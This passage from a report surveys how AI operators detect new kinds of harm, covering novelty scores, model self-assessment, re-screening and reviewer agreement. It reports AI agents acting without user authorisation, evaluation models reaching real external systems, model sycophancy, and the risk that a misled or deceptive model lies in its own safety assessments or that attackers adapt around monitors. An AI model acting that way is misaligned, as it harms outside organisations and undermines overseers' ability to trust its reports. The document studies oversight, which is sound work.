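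Annamalai and colleagues tested their attack on Urania with ε = 25, which provides very little formal protection. With Claude models, the attack's share of correct answers still fell from 100% to 48%, because the noise sometimes put an unrelated disease in the description. They also note that Urania covers topics less completely than a system without the guarantee and protects single conversations rather than everything a user has written.

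Google has used Urania on real conversations to study what people ask its image generator to make. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026) describes the study and reports that evaluators had preferred Urania's summaries to non-private ones. *SHIP* (2026) tests five methods with strict privacy guarantees, including Urania. These methods seem preferable to Clio for publishing broad trends, but they are a poor choice for a safety team looking for rare harms, because the team needs to see small groups of conversations.

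### Sangfor's novelty score

Clio searches for groups of similar conversations, whether or not the moderation model has learned about them. Sangfor's system, SESG (short for Self-Evolving Safety Guardrails), starts from the moderation model's training data and looks for conversations that are far from it. Ming and colleagues give each conversation x the novelty score

s(x) = (1/10) Σ (1 − cos(φ(x), φ(x′)))

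The sum covers the ten training examples x′ closest to x. The embedding model BGE-M3 produces the embeddings φ, and the cosine is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. The score is therefore the average distance in meaning from x to its ten nearest training examples, whether harmful or harmless.

SESG scores every training example against the others and sets its threshold at the 99th percentile of those scores. It keeps live conversations that score above the threshold and groups them into clusters. When a cluster reaches 30 members, Sangfor's security staff review it and decide whether it is a new harm, a harmless change or noise.

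Suppose the threshold is 0.30. A coding question whose ten nearest examples have an average cosine of 0.85 scores 0.15, so SESG ignores it. A gambling request with an average cosine of 0.62 scores 0.38, so SESG keeps it. After Sangfor adds gambling examples to the training data, similar requests will have closer neighbours and lower scores. SESG recalculates the threshold with each new version of the guardrail.

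This prevents staff from seeing the same harm repeatedly, but it could also hide related harms. Sangfor's new training examples include harmless discussions of gambling as well as harmful requests. A new gambling harm that closely resembled those discussions might no longer look unusual.

### How many conversations pass the threshold

By design, 1% of the training examples score above the threshold. If ordinary traffic resembles the training data, about 10,000 of every one million daily conversations will also score above it, even when nothing new is present. If clusters average 50 conversations each, staff would have 200 clusters to examine every day.

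The real number could be much higher because Sangfor's training data isn't a random sample of traffic. A harmless conversation about beekeeping may be far from every training example because no client asked for examples about beekeeping.

The 1% figure can be wrong even for similar data. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) developed *AdaptiveGuard* with the toll-road company Transurban, and it also sets its threshold at the 99th percentile of training scores. They tested it on 954 ordinary prompts from the validation split of its training dataset. The reported precision and recall imply that about 33 of these prompts, or 3.5%, exceeded the threshold. AdaptiveGuard measures distance inside a model trained on the same examples, so its training scores may be unusually low. SESG uses a separate embedding model and leaves out the example it is scoring, which should reduce this problem.

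A filter like this can still be very useful. Suppose that a new harm occurs in 100 of a million conversations and that half of them pass the threshold:

| Ordinary conversations that pass | Number per day | Harmful conversations that pass | Harmful share of those kept |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | about 10,000 | 50 | 0.50% |
| 3.5% | about 35,000 | 50 | 0.14% |
| 10% | about 100,000 | 50 | 0.05% |

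In the first row, the harm is 50 times as common among the conversations SESG keeps as in all traffic, but in the last row it is only five times as common. If conversations containing the harm passed the filter no more often than ordinary ones, the filter would discard most of them and make the rest no easier to find.

With 50 cases passing each day, the harm could reach the 30-member minimum on the first day if the clustering kept the cases together. An operator with 20,000 conversations a day would have only one such case pass each day, so reaching the minimum would take about a month. The operator would also have to keep a month of conversations and cluster them together, which would let more harmless topics reach 30 members too.

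The minimum saves staff from reading isolated oddities. Like Clio's minimum, it also excludes the rarest harms, however serious. An operator could set a lower minimum for clusters that involve severe harm, but would need a way to recognise severity in a category that nobody has named.

### Why AdaptiveGuard's detector did not fire

AdaptiveGuard uses a different measure of distance. It calculates the average position of the safe training prompts and of the unsafe ones, and then finds how far a new prompt x lies from each:

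d(x) = √((f(x) − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ))

Here f(x) is the guardrail's internal representation of the prompt, μ is the average for one class, and Σ is a matrix describing how much the training prompts vary in each direction. This is the Mahalanobis distance, which counts a deviation as larger if training prompts vary little in that direction. AdaptiveGuard takes the smaller of the two distances and treats the prompt as new if that distance exceeds the threshold.

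In Yang and colleagues' tests, AdaptiveGuard had an F1 of 96.1. However, the prompts it had to detect were all known harms in unusual forms, such as encoded text and role-play, and it had been trained to separate ordinary language from a large collection of such disguised prompts. Plain-language prompts counted as familiar in the test even when they were harmful. AdaptiveGuard was therefore designed to detect unfamiliar forms, and its high F1 is no evidence that it can detect new kinds of harm.

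This would explain why the detector marked no examples of either kind of misinformation as unusual in Ming and colleagues' tests. AdaptiveGuard's F1 was 18.80 on territorial sovereignty and 70.05 on physical harm. Even the second score is unimpressive, because a classifier that flagged everything would have an F1 of 67 on a test set that was half harmful. The detector marked 20–60% of the examples as unusual for the four other threats, which were gambling and three disguised forms of known harms.

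Sangfor's guardrail scored 98.98 and 99.21 on the two kinds of misinformation after retraining, but Sangfor's staff had already confirmed both harms and supplied examples before it began. AdaptiveGuard had to detect harms by itself, so these results do not show that SESG's novelty score is a better detector.

### Whether the novelty score finds new harms

Ming and colleagues argue that new content is far from the training data in meaning, even when its wording is ordinary. That is plausible for gambling requests sent to a bank's chatbot, but less convincing for some of their own examples of territorial misinformation, which put a false claim inside an otherwise trivial question. One of these questions is about hot pot, and an embedding of the whole message might mostly reflect the food, which would place the message close to harmless questions about cooking.

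Their experiments measure how well the guardrail classifies each threat after retraining and how quickly Sangfor can update it. The ablation tests, which change one part of the system at a time, cover the selection of training data and a later stage of training. None of the experiments measure what share of new harms the novelty score finds, or how many of the clusters it sends to staff turn out to be harmful. The paper doesn't attribute any of Sangfor's 15 new threat scenarios to the score, and according to the paper, such gaps still come to light mainly through customers.

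An operator can estimate the missing figures by testing with a harm it already knows, such as drug dealing. It removes every example of that harm from the reference data, recalculates the threshold, and counts how many real conversations about drug dealing pass. It can then add those conversations to a normal day's traffic at different rates to find how common the harm must be before a cluster reaches 30 members. Repeating this for each category in the taxonomy would show which ones the score tends to miss. The results would probably be somewhat optimistic, because harms people have already noticed may be easier to find than unnoticed ones.

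## Finding unnamed harms with model reviewers and outside reports

Clustering and novelty scores can flag unfamiliar conversations, but someone still has to recognise the harm in them. A capable language model can do some of this review. People outside the company, including users, investigators and competitors, also notice harms that don't show up in its logs.

### Asking an open question

Suppose a bank's moderation model is trained on twelve categories of harm, and gambling isn't one of them. It can only label a customer's message about betting as one of those twelve or as "acceptable". The bank can instead ask a general-purpose model an open question, such as whether the conversation could lead to harm and, if so, to whom and how. The answer might be that the customer wants a loan to win back gambling losses, even though nobody had thought of gambling as a category.

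An operator looking for new harms can ask separately whether a conversation could be harmful and whether any category in the taxonomy covers the harm. Staff then read the conversations where the first answer is "yes" and the second is "no". The first question needs an explicit "no harm" option.

*The bitter lesson of misuse detection* argues that detecting misuse is itself a capability, so more powerful general models can detect subtle problems that specialised filters miss. This approach would be expensive, because a large model would have to read every conversation a second time.

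### How self-assessment works

Anthropic's self-assessment, which the company announced in October 2026 after using it since June, avoids most of that second reading. The model that had the conversation also reviews it:

1. Claude responds to the user as usual.
2. The system adds a short instruction asking Claude to reflect on the safety of the conversation.
3. Claude reports whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm it involves, how urgently a person should review it, and whether Claude refused. It also gives a one-sentence explanation.
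4. The system stores this assessment separately. The user doesn't see it, and it doesn't become part of the later conversation.

Self-assessment takes little compute because of the key–value cache. As a language model reads, it calculates a set of numbers for each token and stores them so that it doesn't have to process the earlier text again for every new token. When Claude finishes its response, the whole conversation is still in this cache. Suppose the conversation has 5,000 tokens. A separate classifier as large as Claude would have to read all of them plus, say, 3,000 tokens of safety rules, for a total of 8,000. Self-assessment might process only 80 new tokens, or 1% as many, with 50 for the instruction and 30 for the answer.

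The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Ifeng), in *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！* (2026), reports that self-assessment added less than 2% to the computation in real traffic, while some separate safety models use almost a quarter of a system's computing power. According to the article, Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model, read the full safety rules and wrote example assessments for Claude to imitate in training. Reinforcement learning then rewarded Claude for using the right format and giving the correct verdict, category, subcategory, refusal status and priority.

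Self-assessment is less open-ended than the question to the bank's model because this training taught Claude to sort harms into categories that Anthropic had already written. The explanation is the part most likely to describe something those categories don't cover.

### What it caught

At a 1% false-positive rate, self-assessment on Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones. Ifeng reports that in a comparison of four model sizes, the smallest caught about 16% and the largest 96% at the same false-positive rate. Zhang and colleagues therefore expect the method to improve as Claude does.

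The experiment most relevant to unnamed harms removed all examples of cyberattacks or financial fraud from the self-assessment training data. Claude's recall on the missing harm barely fell, and for fraud it stayed at 80% or higher. A moderation model with no fraud examples would probably do much worse. But Claude had surely read about fraud during its original training, and everyone already agrees that fraud is harmful. The experiment shows that Claude can apply a familiar idea without specific examples of it, which is easier than recognising a harm that nobody has described.

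On a service with ten million harmless conversations a day, a 1% false-positive rate would produce about 100,000 false flags daily, so Anthropic groups the flags by organisation every night. Accounts with several high-priority flags in a day go to its safety team. Grouping helps separate harmful accounts from harmless ones. Suppose investigators look only at accounts with at least five flags in a day. If errors are independent, a harmless account with 100 conversations a day would reach five flags on about 0.3% of days. If self-assessment catches 78% of harmful conversations, an account with ten of them among its 100 would reach five flags on more than 99% of days.

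Real errors aren't independent. For example, a security company's legitimate work can look suspicious in every conversation. Administrators can describe authorised work in the instruction, and Claude then flags only what falls outside that description. Grouping conversations by account also doesn't help detect a harm that appears once in each of many accounts.

According to Zhang and colleagues, self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed. Ifeng reports that in one case it found more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse from a single API customer, and Anthropic sent evidence to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. In September 2026, self-assessment led Anthropic to a group using Claude Code to automate romance and investment scams.

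These finds are valuable, but child abuse and fraud were already on the list of harms. Self-assessment also recorded cases in which Claude, working as an agent, took actions its user hadn't authorised. These cases are a better candidate for a new kind of harm, because a taxonomy of user misuse could easily lack a category for harm that the model causes by itself.

### Harms that both models miss

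The 78% measures agreement with another model, so it leaves out harms that both models miss. If the same classifier also labels which conversations are harmless, a new harm that only self-assessment detects would count as a false positive.

Comparing the two models' flags can't reliably reveal how much they both miss. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching animals twice and counting how many turn up both times. If the catches contain n₁ and n₂ animals, and m animals are in both, the estimated population is

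N = n₁ × n₂ / m

Now suppose 1,000 conversations are harmful. The stronger classifier flags 800 of them. Self-assessment flags 624 (78%) of those 800 and 20 of the other 200. The formula gives 800 × 644 / 624, or about 826 harmful conversations. The two models have found 820 between them, so an operator would conclude that about six remain, when there are actually 180.

The formula assumes that when one model misses a conversation, the other is no more likely to miss it. If self-assessment had also found 78% of the 200, the estimate would have been exactly 1,000. But self-assessment was trained on another Claude model's verdicts, so it can miss the same kinds of conversations as that model. People who read a random sample may miss different kinds.

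### A misled model judging itself

O'Shei (2026) objects in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context* that if a prompt has persuaded Claude to help with something harmful, the same model then has to recognise the harm with that prompt still in its context. A small moderation model understands less of the context, but it is separate from the model that was misled.

A model that reviews its own responses can also miss harms without deliberate deception. If an update makes the model sycophantic, the updated model may also fail to flag flattery. Because each update changes both the responses and the reviewer, a fall in flags could mean that the model behaves better or that it reviews more leniently. An operator can check by having the old and new versions review the same stored conversations.

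Ifeng adds that a model that can deceive people in its responses could also lie in its assessments. A different model should therefore do at least some of the reviewing for harms that the first model causes.

Anthropic responds to the objection by saying that self-assessment is one layer among several. O'Shei also expects operators to keep both self-assessment and independent controls. The layers help less if they miss the same conversations. If self-assessment misses 22% of harmful conversations and a separate classifier misses 30%, together they miss 6.6% if their errors are independent, but 22% if the classifier also misses everything that self-assessment misses.

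Self-assessment is weak at blocking attacks in real time. When Anthropic tested it for this, attackers' success rate fell only from 79% to 54%, because they could see which attempts it blocked and adjust. Anthropic therefore runs it in the background, where users get no signal that it has flagged them. This suits finding new harms, but the harmful response has already reached the user by the time anyone investigates.

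### Re-screening stored conversations

A newer model can review an operator's old conversations with better judgement or a new question, but only if the operator hasn't deleted the raw text. The model has to process all the text again because the original cache no longer exists.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, provides a large example from the eleven months when the company's biological-weapons filters were off on its contractor platforms. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. As The Next Web describes, Anthropic then had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message they had sent for harmful biological content:

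| Stage | Transcripts |
|---|---:|
| Flagged as high risk | 1,197 |
| From Anthropic's own teams | 757 |
| From deliberate red-teaming (authorised attempts to make a model misbehave) | 378 |
| Remaining | 62 |

Staff read all 62, along with 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could be used for both good and harm.

This is good evidence about the 62 but weaker evidence about the rest. Sonnet 5 flagged roughly one transcript for every 111,000 exchanges, which made the review manageable, but such a strict standard may have missed subtler requests. The red-teaming transcripts also deserve a closer look, because Anthropic acknowledged that one of its vendors could probably have hired a malicious person, including for red-teaming. If the 30 came from the 378 flagged transcripts and none showed misuse, the 378 could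 still include up to about 35 cases, at 95% confidence.

Red-teaming can test the re-screening. The operator knows which exercises involved dangerous requests, so it can count how many of those requests the newer model flagged. The model might flag a smaller share of requests from people who disguise their purpose better than the red team did.

*Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (Stan, 2026) describes a second, much larger review, in which Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found four cybersecurity evaluations where its models had accessed the open internet without authorisation. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to real systems. In one case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accessed other organisations' systems in January 2026, and Anthropic didn't discover it until August.

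Both searches began with a fairly specific question. Re-screening can show how long a harm has been present, but someone usually has to suspect the harm first.

### What other companies disclose

In the case of the evaluation incidents, a letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, says that Anthropic began reviewing its transcripts on 23 July 2026, two days after its competitor OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic confirms that OpenAI's disclosure prompted its investigation.

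According to the letter, nothing in Anthropic's account suggested that its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, similarly criticises the company's confidence that its monitoring would reveal serious misbehaviour. The criticism seems fair, because the records had been available for months but nobody had searched them for the right thing.

A disclosure can therefore warn an operator about a harm before anyone notices it in the operator's own traffic. But companies choose what to disclose and may wait until they have fixed the problem. They also rarely publish the conversations, so other operators learn what to look for but don't get examples for training.

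### Reports from users and customers

Users and customers can recognise a harm without knowing the taxonomy. The bank that reported gambling requests to Sangfor knew what its chatbot was supposed to do, and early feedback helped OpenAI notice GPT-4o's sycophancy within days. Outsiders also notice failures that the operator isn't monitoring. In April 2026, a tip led Anthropic to contractors who had exploited a flaw to gain unauthorised access to its models. The company contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, but the access route had been open for several weeks.

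However, a fraudster won't report that a chatbot helped with a fraud, and the victim may not know that a chatbot was involved. The number of reports depends on how often people complain as well as how often the harm occurs:

expected reports = number of cases × share of cases reported

If one harm has 1,000 cases and people report 5% of them, the operator receives 50 reports. If another harm has 10,000 cases and people report 0.1% of them, the operator receives only ten. The second harm is ten times as common as the first, but the report counts make it look one-fifth as common.

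Reports are more useful if staff can find the conversation behind them. Anthropic advises companies that build products on Claude to store an ID with each API call and consider assigning IDs to users. Staff can then read the reported conversation, describe what seems wrong, and have a model search stored traffic for similar cases.

### Threat investigations

Threat investigators start from suspicious people or accounts and try to reconstruct the whole operation. They can combine conversations with outside evidence, such as the websites an attacker controls, to find harm in requests that look ordinary on their own.

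Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in seven areas ranging from cyberattacks to scams. One group, which Anthropic links to Russian espionage, used AI agents to check whether security products had detected its malware and to rebuild it if they had. Anthropic identified more than 20 organisations the group had targeted. Investigators could see who was using the code and against whom, whereas a moderation model might be shown only a request to fix some code.

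Anthropic hopes that other developers will use the cases to recognise similar patterns. The company chose the most notable and novel cases instead of typical ones, so they are most useful as descriptions to search for and can't show how common each kind of misuse is. Only one case, of illicit distillation (using a model's outputs to train a copy), involved Anthropic's Fable or Mythos models. Stronger safeguards may explain this, but investigators may also have missed other misuse of these models.

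This work is also better at finding harms caused by malicious users, such as criminals and spies. It is poorly suited to detecting that a chatbot makes lonely people more isolated, because there is no malicious account to investigate. Publication can also come months after the first case, so other operators may learn about a pattern long after it reaches their own services.

### News coverage and incident databases

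Incident databases collect accounts of harm from many companies' systems. They can include what happened after a conversation ended, such as an injury or a lawsuit, which an operator's logs almost never show. This makes them useful for finding harms from conversations that looked acceptable.

The public AI Incident Database and the OECD's incident monitor rely heavily on news reports. Journalists reasonably choose dramatic or unusual events, so an operator that treats their coverage as a measure of frequency will set the wrong priorities. A single death may lead to dozens of articles, while thousands of small financial losses lead to none. Harms in languages or countries with little press coverage are also easy to miss. When a subject becomes fashionable, recorded incidents can rise even if the harm does not.

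Coverage of Anthropic's threat report illustrates this selection. The headline of PBS News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (2026) mentions only biological weapons. The report's PDF edition has ten pages on biological misuse, 37 on cyber operations, 40 on influence operations and four on scams and fraud. Neither the headline nor the page counts measure how many people each harm affects, and ordinary scams could well affect the most.

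An operator can reduce this bias by counting distinct events instead of articles, then searching its own traffic for each pattern before deciding how much attention to give it. If the operator finds no cases, it should check that the search can find realistic examples before concluding that the harm is absent.

### Comparing the discovery methods

The methods differ mainly in what has to happen before someone notices a harm:

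| Method | What it can find | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Random audit sample | Harms of any kind that reviewers can recognise, with an estimate of prevalence | Very rare harms, and harms spread over several conversations |
| Replayed prompts, read without a fixed list of faults | New behaviour after a model update | New uses that the prompts don't include |
| Alarms on live traffic | Large or sudden changes | Rare harms, and harms already present in the reference window |
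| Clustering | Repeated patterns and coordinated accounts | Isolated cases, and harms hidden in broad clusters |
| Novelty scores | Conversations far from the training data | Harms that resemble harmless training examples |
| Self-assessment | Harms that need context to understand, at low cost | Harms the model considers acceptable or has been misled about |
| Re-screening | Older cases of a newly suspected harm | Conversations the operator has deleted, and questions nobody asks |
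| User and customer reports | Harms that people experience directly | Harms that users want or victims can't trace |
| Threat investigations | Organised misuse across accounts and services | Harms without a malicious actor |
| News and incident databases | Consequences outside the conversation | Common but undramatic harms |
| Other companies' disclosures | Failures that several companies may share | Anything companies haven't noticed or keep private |

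Published work gives no good basis for ranking these methods because it reports many finds but few attempts to count what each method missed. Still, two of the clearest examples of harms that existing checks didn't cover, gambling at Sangfor and sycophancy at OpenAI, became apparent largely through customers or users. The evidence for automated methods is stronger for finding more cases of harms that people already understand than for finding new kinds of harm.

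An operator could collect better evidence by recording which method first detected each confirmed harm, when the harm began, and which other methods detected it later. It should also run the automated methods on conversations containing harms that people reported first. If self-assessment repeatedly rates those conversations as acceptable, running it on more traffic won't help, and the operator would do better to spend the money on audits.

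## Deciding whether a pattern is a new category of harm

After an operator's staff find suspicious conversations through clusters, novelty scores and customer reports, they have to decide whether the conversations show a new category of harm. If they create a category for a passing fashion, the moderation model will flag harmless users, but if they dismiss a real harm, it can continue for months.

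### Four possible verdicts

As Ming and colleagues describe, Sangfor's reviewers choose between three verdicts on a cluster: a new harm, a harmless change or noise. Known harms in a new form mostly reach the team by another route, because they vary too much for reliable automatic detection. Staff collect them from clients' feedback, internal red-teaming, recent research papers and security forums. A cluster can still turn out to contain an old harm in unfamiliar wording, though, so it makes sense to allow a fourth verdict:

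| Verdict | What reviewers find | What the operator does |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | The conversations share no purpose, or the group breaks up when the clustering runs again | Records the decision |
| Harmless change | A shared purpose, but no plausible way for anyone to get hurt | Adds harmless training examples if the moderation model flags them |
| Known harm in a new form | In plain words, the request fits an existing category | Adds examples to that category |
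| Harm with new content | Somebody could get hurt, and no category covers it | Writes a new category |

To tell a new harm from a known harm in a new form, a reviewer can restate what the user wants in one plain sentence and look for it in the taxonomy. Running that sentence through the moderation model is a useful extra check, but the model can miss plain examples of harms it was trained to detect. If the taxonomy covers the request and the model misses even the plain version, the existing category needs more training examples, and a new category would duplicate it.

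Sangfor treats each confirmed cluster as one type of harm, but a cluster can also include harmless conversations. Suppose a bank finds 40 conversations about betting. In 22, customers want help borrowing money to gamble. In 12, they want to block gambling payments on their cards, and the other six are about football results. All 40 share a topic, but only the 22 about borrowing share a harm, so only those should shape the new category. Reviewers should read the whole cluster if they can. If a tenth of a cluster is harmful, someone who reads ten random conversations has about a 35% chance of seeing no harmful ones.

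Published lists of AI harms can help reviewers name what they have found, but a harm's absence from these lists is weak evidence that it is new. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović et al., 2025) compared 2,863 risks that developers had described with 967 from research and 869 recorded incidents. Malicious use and misinformation made up the largest share of incidents but were underrepresented in both lists of risks. Other lists include many harms that a moderation model could not detect in chatbot conversations. *LLM Harms* (Chen, Atkinson et al., 2025), for example, includes carbon emissions and the pay of data labellers.

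### Writing the definition

A definition should let a reviewer who has never seen the cluster label a new conversation correctly. For the bank, it might read:

- **Harm:** customers lose money they can't afford because the chatbot helped them gamble.
- **Included:** responses that explain how to place bets, choose stakes or borrow money for gambling.
- **Excluded:** responses about blocking gambling payments, treating addiction, paying tax on winnings or investing in casino companies.
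- **Unit:** one response, read together with the messages before it.
- **Overlap:** if the customer also plans to lie to a lender, reviewers mark fraud as well.

The rule on overlap matters because harms often fit more than one category. When Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues had GPT-4o sort risks that people had already sorted into seven categories, its choices matched theirs 83% of the time. Many of the mismatches were risks that belonged in two categories, so neither answer was clearly wrong. Without a rule for such cases, reviewers who disagree only about the category may appear to disagree about whether something is harmful.

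The definition also needs examples, and the most useful harmless ones closely resemble harmful ones. Sangfor pairs harmful and harmless requests that share a topic and use similar language, so that they differ only in what is being asked for. The bank could pair a customer's request for a loan to win back gambling losses with a question about why lenders care about gambling. If all the harmless examples were about mortgages, a reviewer or a moderation model could label every example correctly just by looking for the word "bet".

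Ming and colleagues found that a general question about harmfulness is too broad for such fine distinctions. Their system therefore turns each description into specific instructions for a model that checks labels. For example, the model may be told to separate gambling instructions from academic or anti-gambling discussion. The system saves what it wrote for the model in case the same harm returns.

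### Measuring whether reviewers agree

Before using a definition, the operator should have at least two people label the same conversations without seeing each other's labels, the moderation model's verdict or the cluster each conversation came from. People who helped write the definition make poor labelers, because they know what they meant by it.

Suppose reviewers A and B label 100 conversations (the counts are invented):

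| | B: harmful | B: harmless | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A: harmful | 30 | 5 | 35 |
| A: harmless | 15 | 50 | 65 |
| Total | 45 | 55 | 100 |

They agree on 80 of the 100, but they would agree on many even if they labelled at random. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each reviewer uses each label. A calls 35% of conversations harmful and B calls 45% harmful, so

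pₑ = (0.35 × 0.45) + (0.65 × 0.55) = 0.515

κ = (0.80 − 0.515) / (1 − 0.515) ≈ 0.59

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. A common rule of thumb calls 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate" and 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial", but those cut-offs are arbitrary. With 100 conversations, the estimate's 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.43 to 0.75, so an increase to 0.65 after a rewrite could easily be due to chance. Labelling 400 conversations would halve the width of the interval.

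Kappa depends on how common the harm is in the sample. Suppose two reviewers label 1,000 random conversations, each marks 15 as harmful, and they agree on only five of those. They agree on 98% of the conversations because nearly everything is harmless, but kappa is 0.32. A sample with plenty of suspected cases and near misses tests the definition better. To compare two versions of a definition, the operator should keep the mix of conversations the same.

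High agreement doesn't prove that the labels are right. Two reviewers with the same training can overlook the same things, and reviewers would agree almost perfectly when applying a definition like "flag every message containing the word 'casino'".

### Bad definitions and real disputes

Low agreement can mean that reviewers read the definition differently, or that they read it the same way but disagree about what is harmful. Rewriting the definition fixes only the first problem.

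Asking reviewers two separate questions can show why they disagree about a pattern. They first say what happened, such as whether the chatbot encouraged the user to prefer its company to other people's, and then whether that was harmful. If they disagree about what happened, the definition is probably vague or the conversation lacks context. If kappa is 0.85 for what happened and 0.35 for whether it was harmful, they mostly disagree about values.

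It also helps to have reviewers relabel some conversations a few weeks later. Reviewers who contradict their own earlier labels are probably unsure what the definition means, while those who are consistent but still differ from their colleagues are more likely to have a real disagreement.

The direction of the disagreements is another clue. In the table, B called 15 conversations harmful that A called harmless, and the reverse happened only five times. If the reviewers were just confused, a split at least this uneven would occur about 4% of the time, so B probably has a stricter standard. The operator can then ask both reviewers to explain their judgments on some of the 15. They might have read "help with gambling" differently, which a sentence in the definition could fix, or A might think adults should be free to gamble with borrowed money.

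More labelling can't settle that kind of dispute. Whoever is responsible for the policy has to decide, and the definition should include the decision so that reviewers apply it even if they disagree. The answer can vary between products. A bank might prohibit help with gambling while a licensed betting company allows it, and a service might set stricter limits for children than for adults. The operator should also keep each reviewer's label, because a majority vote among three reviewers would hide the disagreement.

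### Severity, spread and growth

An operator with several confirmed harms has to decide which to handle first. A simple starting point is

expected harm per week = cases per week × average severity

The severity weights are judgements about values, and they can decide the ranking. Suppose the chatbot gives slightly wrong tax advice in 5,000 conversations a week, with a severity of 1, and deepens users' isolation in 200, with a severity of 20. Multiplying frequency by severity gives totals of 5,000 and 4,000. If the operator raised the severity of isolation to 30, its total would be 6,000 and the order would reverse. The operator should therefore try several plausible weights and see whether the ranking changes.

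Spread matters because if 200 cases come from one account, closing it may be enough, whereas 200 cases across 200 accounts probably require changing the model or its filters. Growth matters because retraining and testing take time. If the isolation cases double every month, they will reach 5,000 a week in under five months. Small counts are a poor guide to growth, though, because a harm that averages one case a week will produce three or more in about 8% of weeks by chance.

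The formula works badly for rare harms that could kill someone or injure many people, and waiting for them to form a cluster is worse. With Sangfor's minimum of 30 conversations, a harm that occurs twice a week would take 15 weeks to reach reviewers even if the novelty score flagged every case. If it flagged half, the wait would be 30 weeks, and about 60 cases would have occurred by then.

A single credible case of severe harm should therefore go straight to a reviewer. One case is too few to measure reviewers' agreement or estimate prevalence, but staff can write a provisional definition, invent near misses with an expert's help, and search stored conversations for similar cases. If the case is a false alarm, the operator has lost a few hours of work. The minimum cluster size is better suited to mild harms, for which a delay does little damage.

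### OpenAI and emotional reliance

The best-documented example of this process is OpenAI's work on emotional reliance and on signs of psychosis or mania. In October 2025, the company published definitions, prevalence estimates and test results for both harms.

OpenAI describes a five-step process: define the problem, begin to measure it, check the definitions with outside experts, reduce the harm, and keep measuring. For each area, staff write a detailed guide describing the properties of sensitive conversations and what good and bad responses look like. The guide on emotional reliance distinguishes healthy use from worrying patterns, such as an exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of real relationships, wellbeing or obligations.

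The mental health guide covers psychosis and mania as well as less severe signs, such as isolated delusions. OpenAI started with psychosis and mania because they are relatively common emergencies with intense symptoms. It left out the most acute form of depression because its existing work on suicide and self-harm already covered it. Checking against the old taxonomy in this way prevents duplicate categories.

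These definitions cover both the user's situation and the model's response, and a moderation model has to distinguish the two. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user says they prefer talking to AI over real people. The model responds warmly but says it is there to add to the good things people provide. The user's message may be a sign of reliance, but the response is what OpenAI wants. A moderation model that treated every such conversation as harmful would mostly flag conversations in which lonely users were getting good answers.

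OpenAI's first estimates count users as well as messages:

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---:|---:|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Heightened emotional attachment | 0.15% | 0.03% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |

The two suicide figures aren't quite comparable, because the share of users counts only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. The three groups also overlap, so adding them would count some people twice.

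The percentages are tiny, but they represent many people. According to OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026), more than a billion people use ChatGPT each week. If the share of users showing signs of heightened attachment were the same as in October 2025, that would be at least 1.5 million people a week.

OpenAI warned that small differences in measurement can greatly change the results for such rare events, and that its estimates might change materially. For example, if a classifier had 80% recall and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, but staff believed that rate was 0.08%, they would estimate a true share of 0.03% as 0.055%. OpenAI also said that its measurements might not be comparable over time because its definitions and tools would change. A later rise or fall could therefore reflect a new definition.

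More than 170 clinicians helped with the work, and psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed over 1,800 responses. OpenAI calls the clinicians' 71–77% agreement "fair" reliability but gives no kappa. Kappa would be between 0.42 and 0.54 if the clinicians had rated half of the responses desirable, but only 0.09 to 0.28 if they had rated 80% desirable. Outsiders can't tell which is closer without the underlying counts.

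The agreement figure also covers only the responses. It doesn't show how often clinicians agree that a user is too attached to a chatbot. That judgement is probably harder, and the prevalence estimates depend on it. OpenAI doesn't say how much of the disagreement came from unclear guides and how much from differences in clinical opinion. Asking the clinicians to judge the facts and the response separately, as described above, could have answered this.

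### What later tests found

OpenAI added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard safety tests. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives the first scores, the share of responses that did not break its policies. Between the August and October versions of GPT-5, the score rose from 50.7% to 97.6% on emotional reliance and from 27.3% to 92.6% on mental health.

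These gains probably overstate the improvement users saw. OpenAI built the tests from difficult cases that its existing models handled badly, so the old model was bound to score poorly. A language model also did the grading. When clinicians compared the October model with the older GPT-4o, they found 42% fewer undesired responses on emotional reliance. The automatic scores imply a drop of about 95% from the August version of GPT-5. The different baselines could explain some of this gap, but so could lenient grading. *CounselBench* (2025), a benchmark built with 100 mental health professionals, found that language models used as judges consistently overrated answers and overlooked safety problems that experts noticed, though newer judges may do better.

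Making the tests standard proved useful almost immediately. In November 2025, OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) reported that both new models did slightly worse on emotional reliance than the versions they replaced. A year earlier, OpenAI would have had no standard score to show this. In early measurements on live traffic, GPT-5.1 Instant seemed to have become worse, though with low statistical confidence, while GPT-5.1 Thinking had improved with high confidence. OpenAI said that the error bars were wide because bad responses are rare and its trials with users were small.

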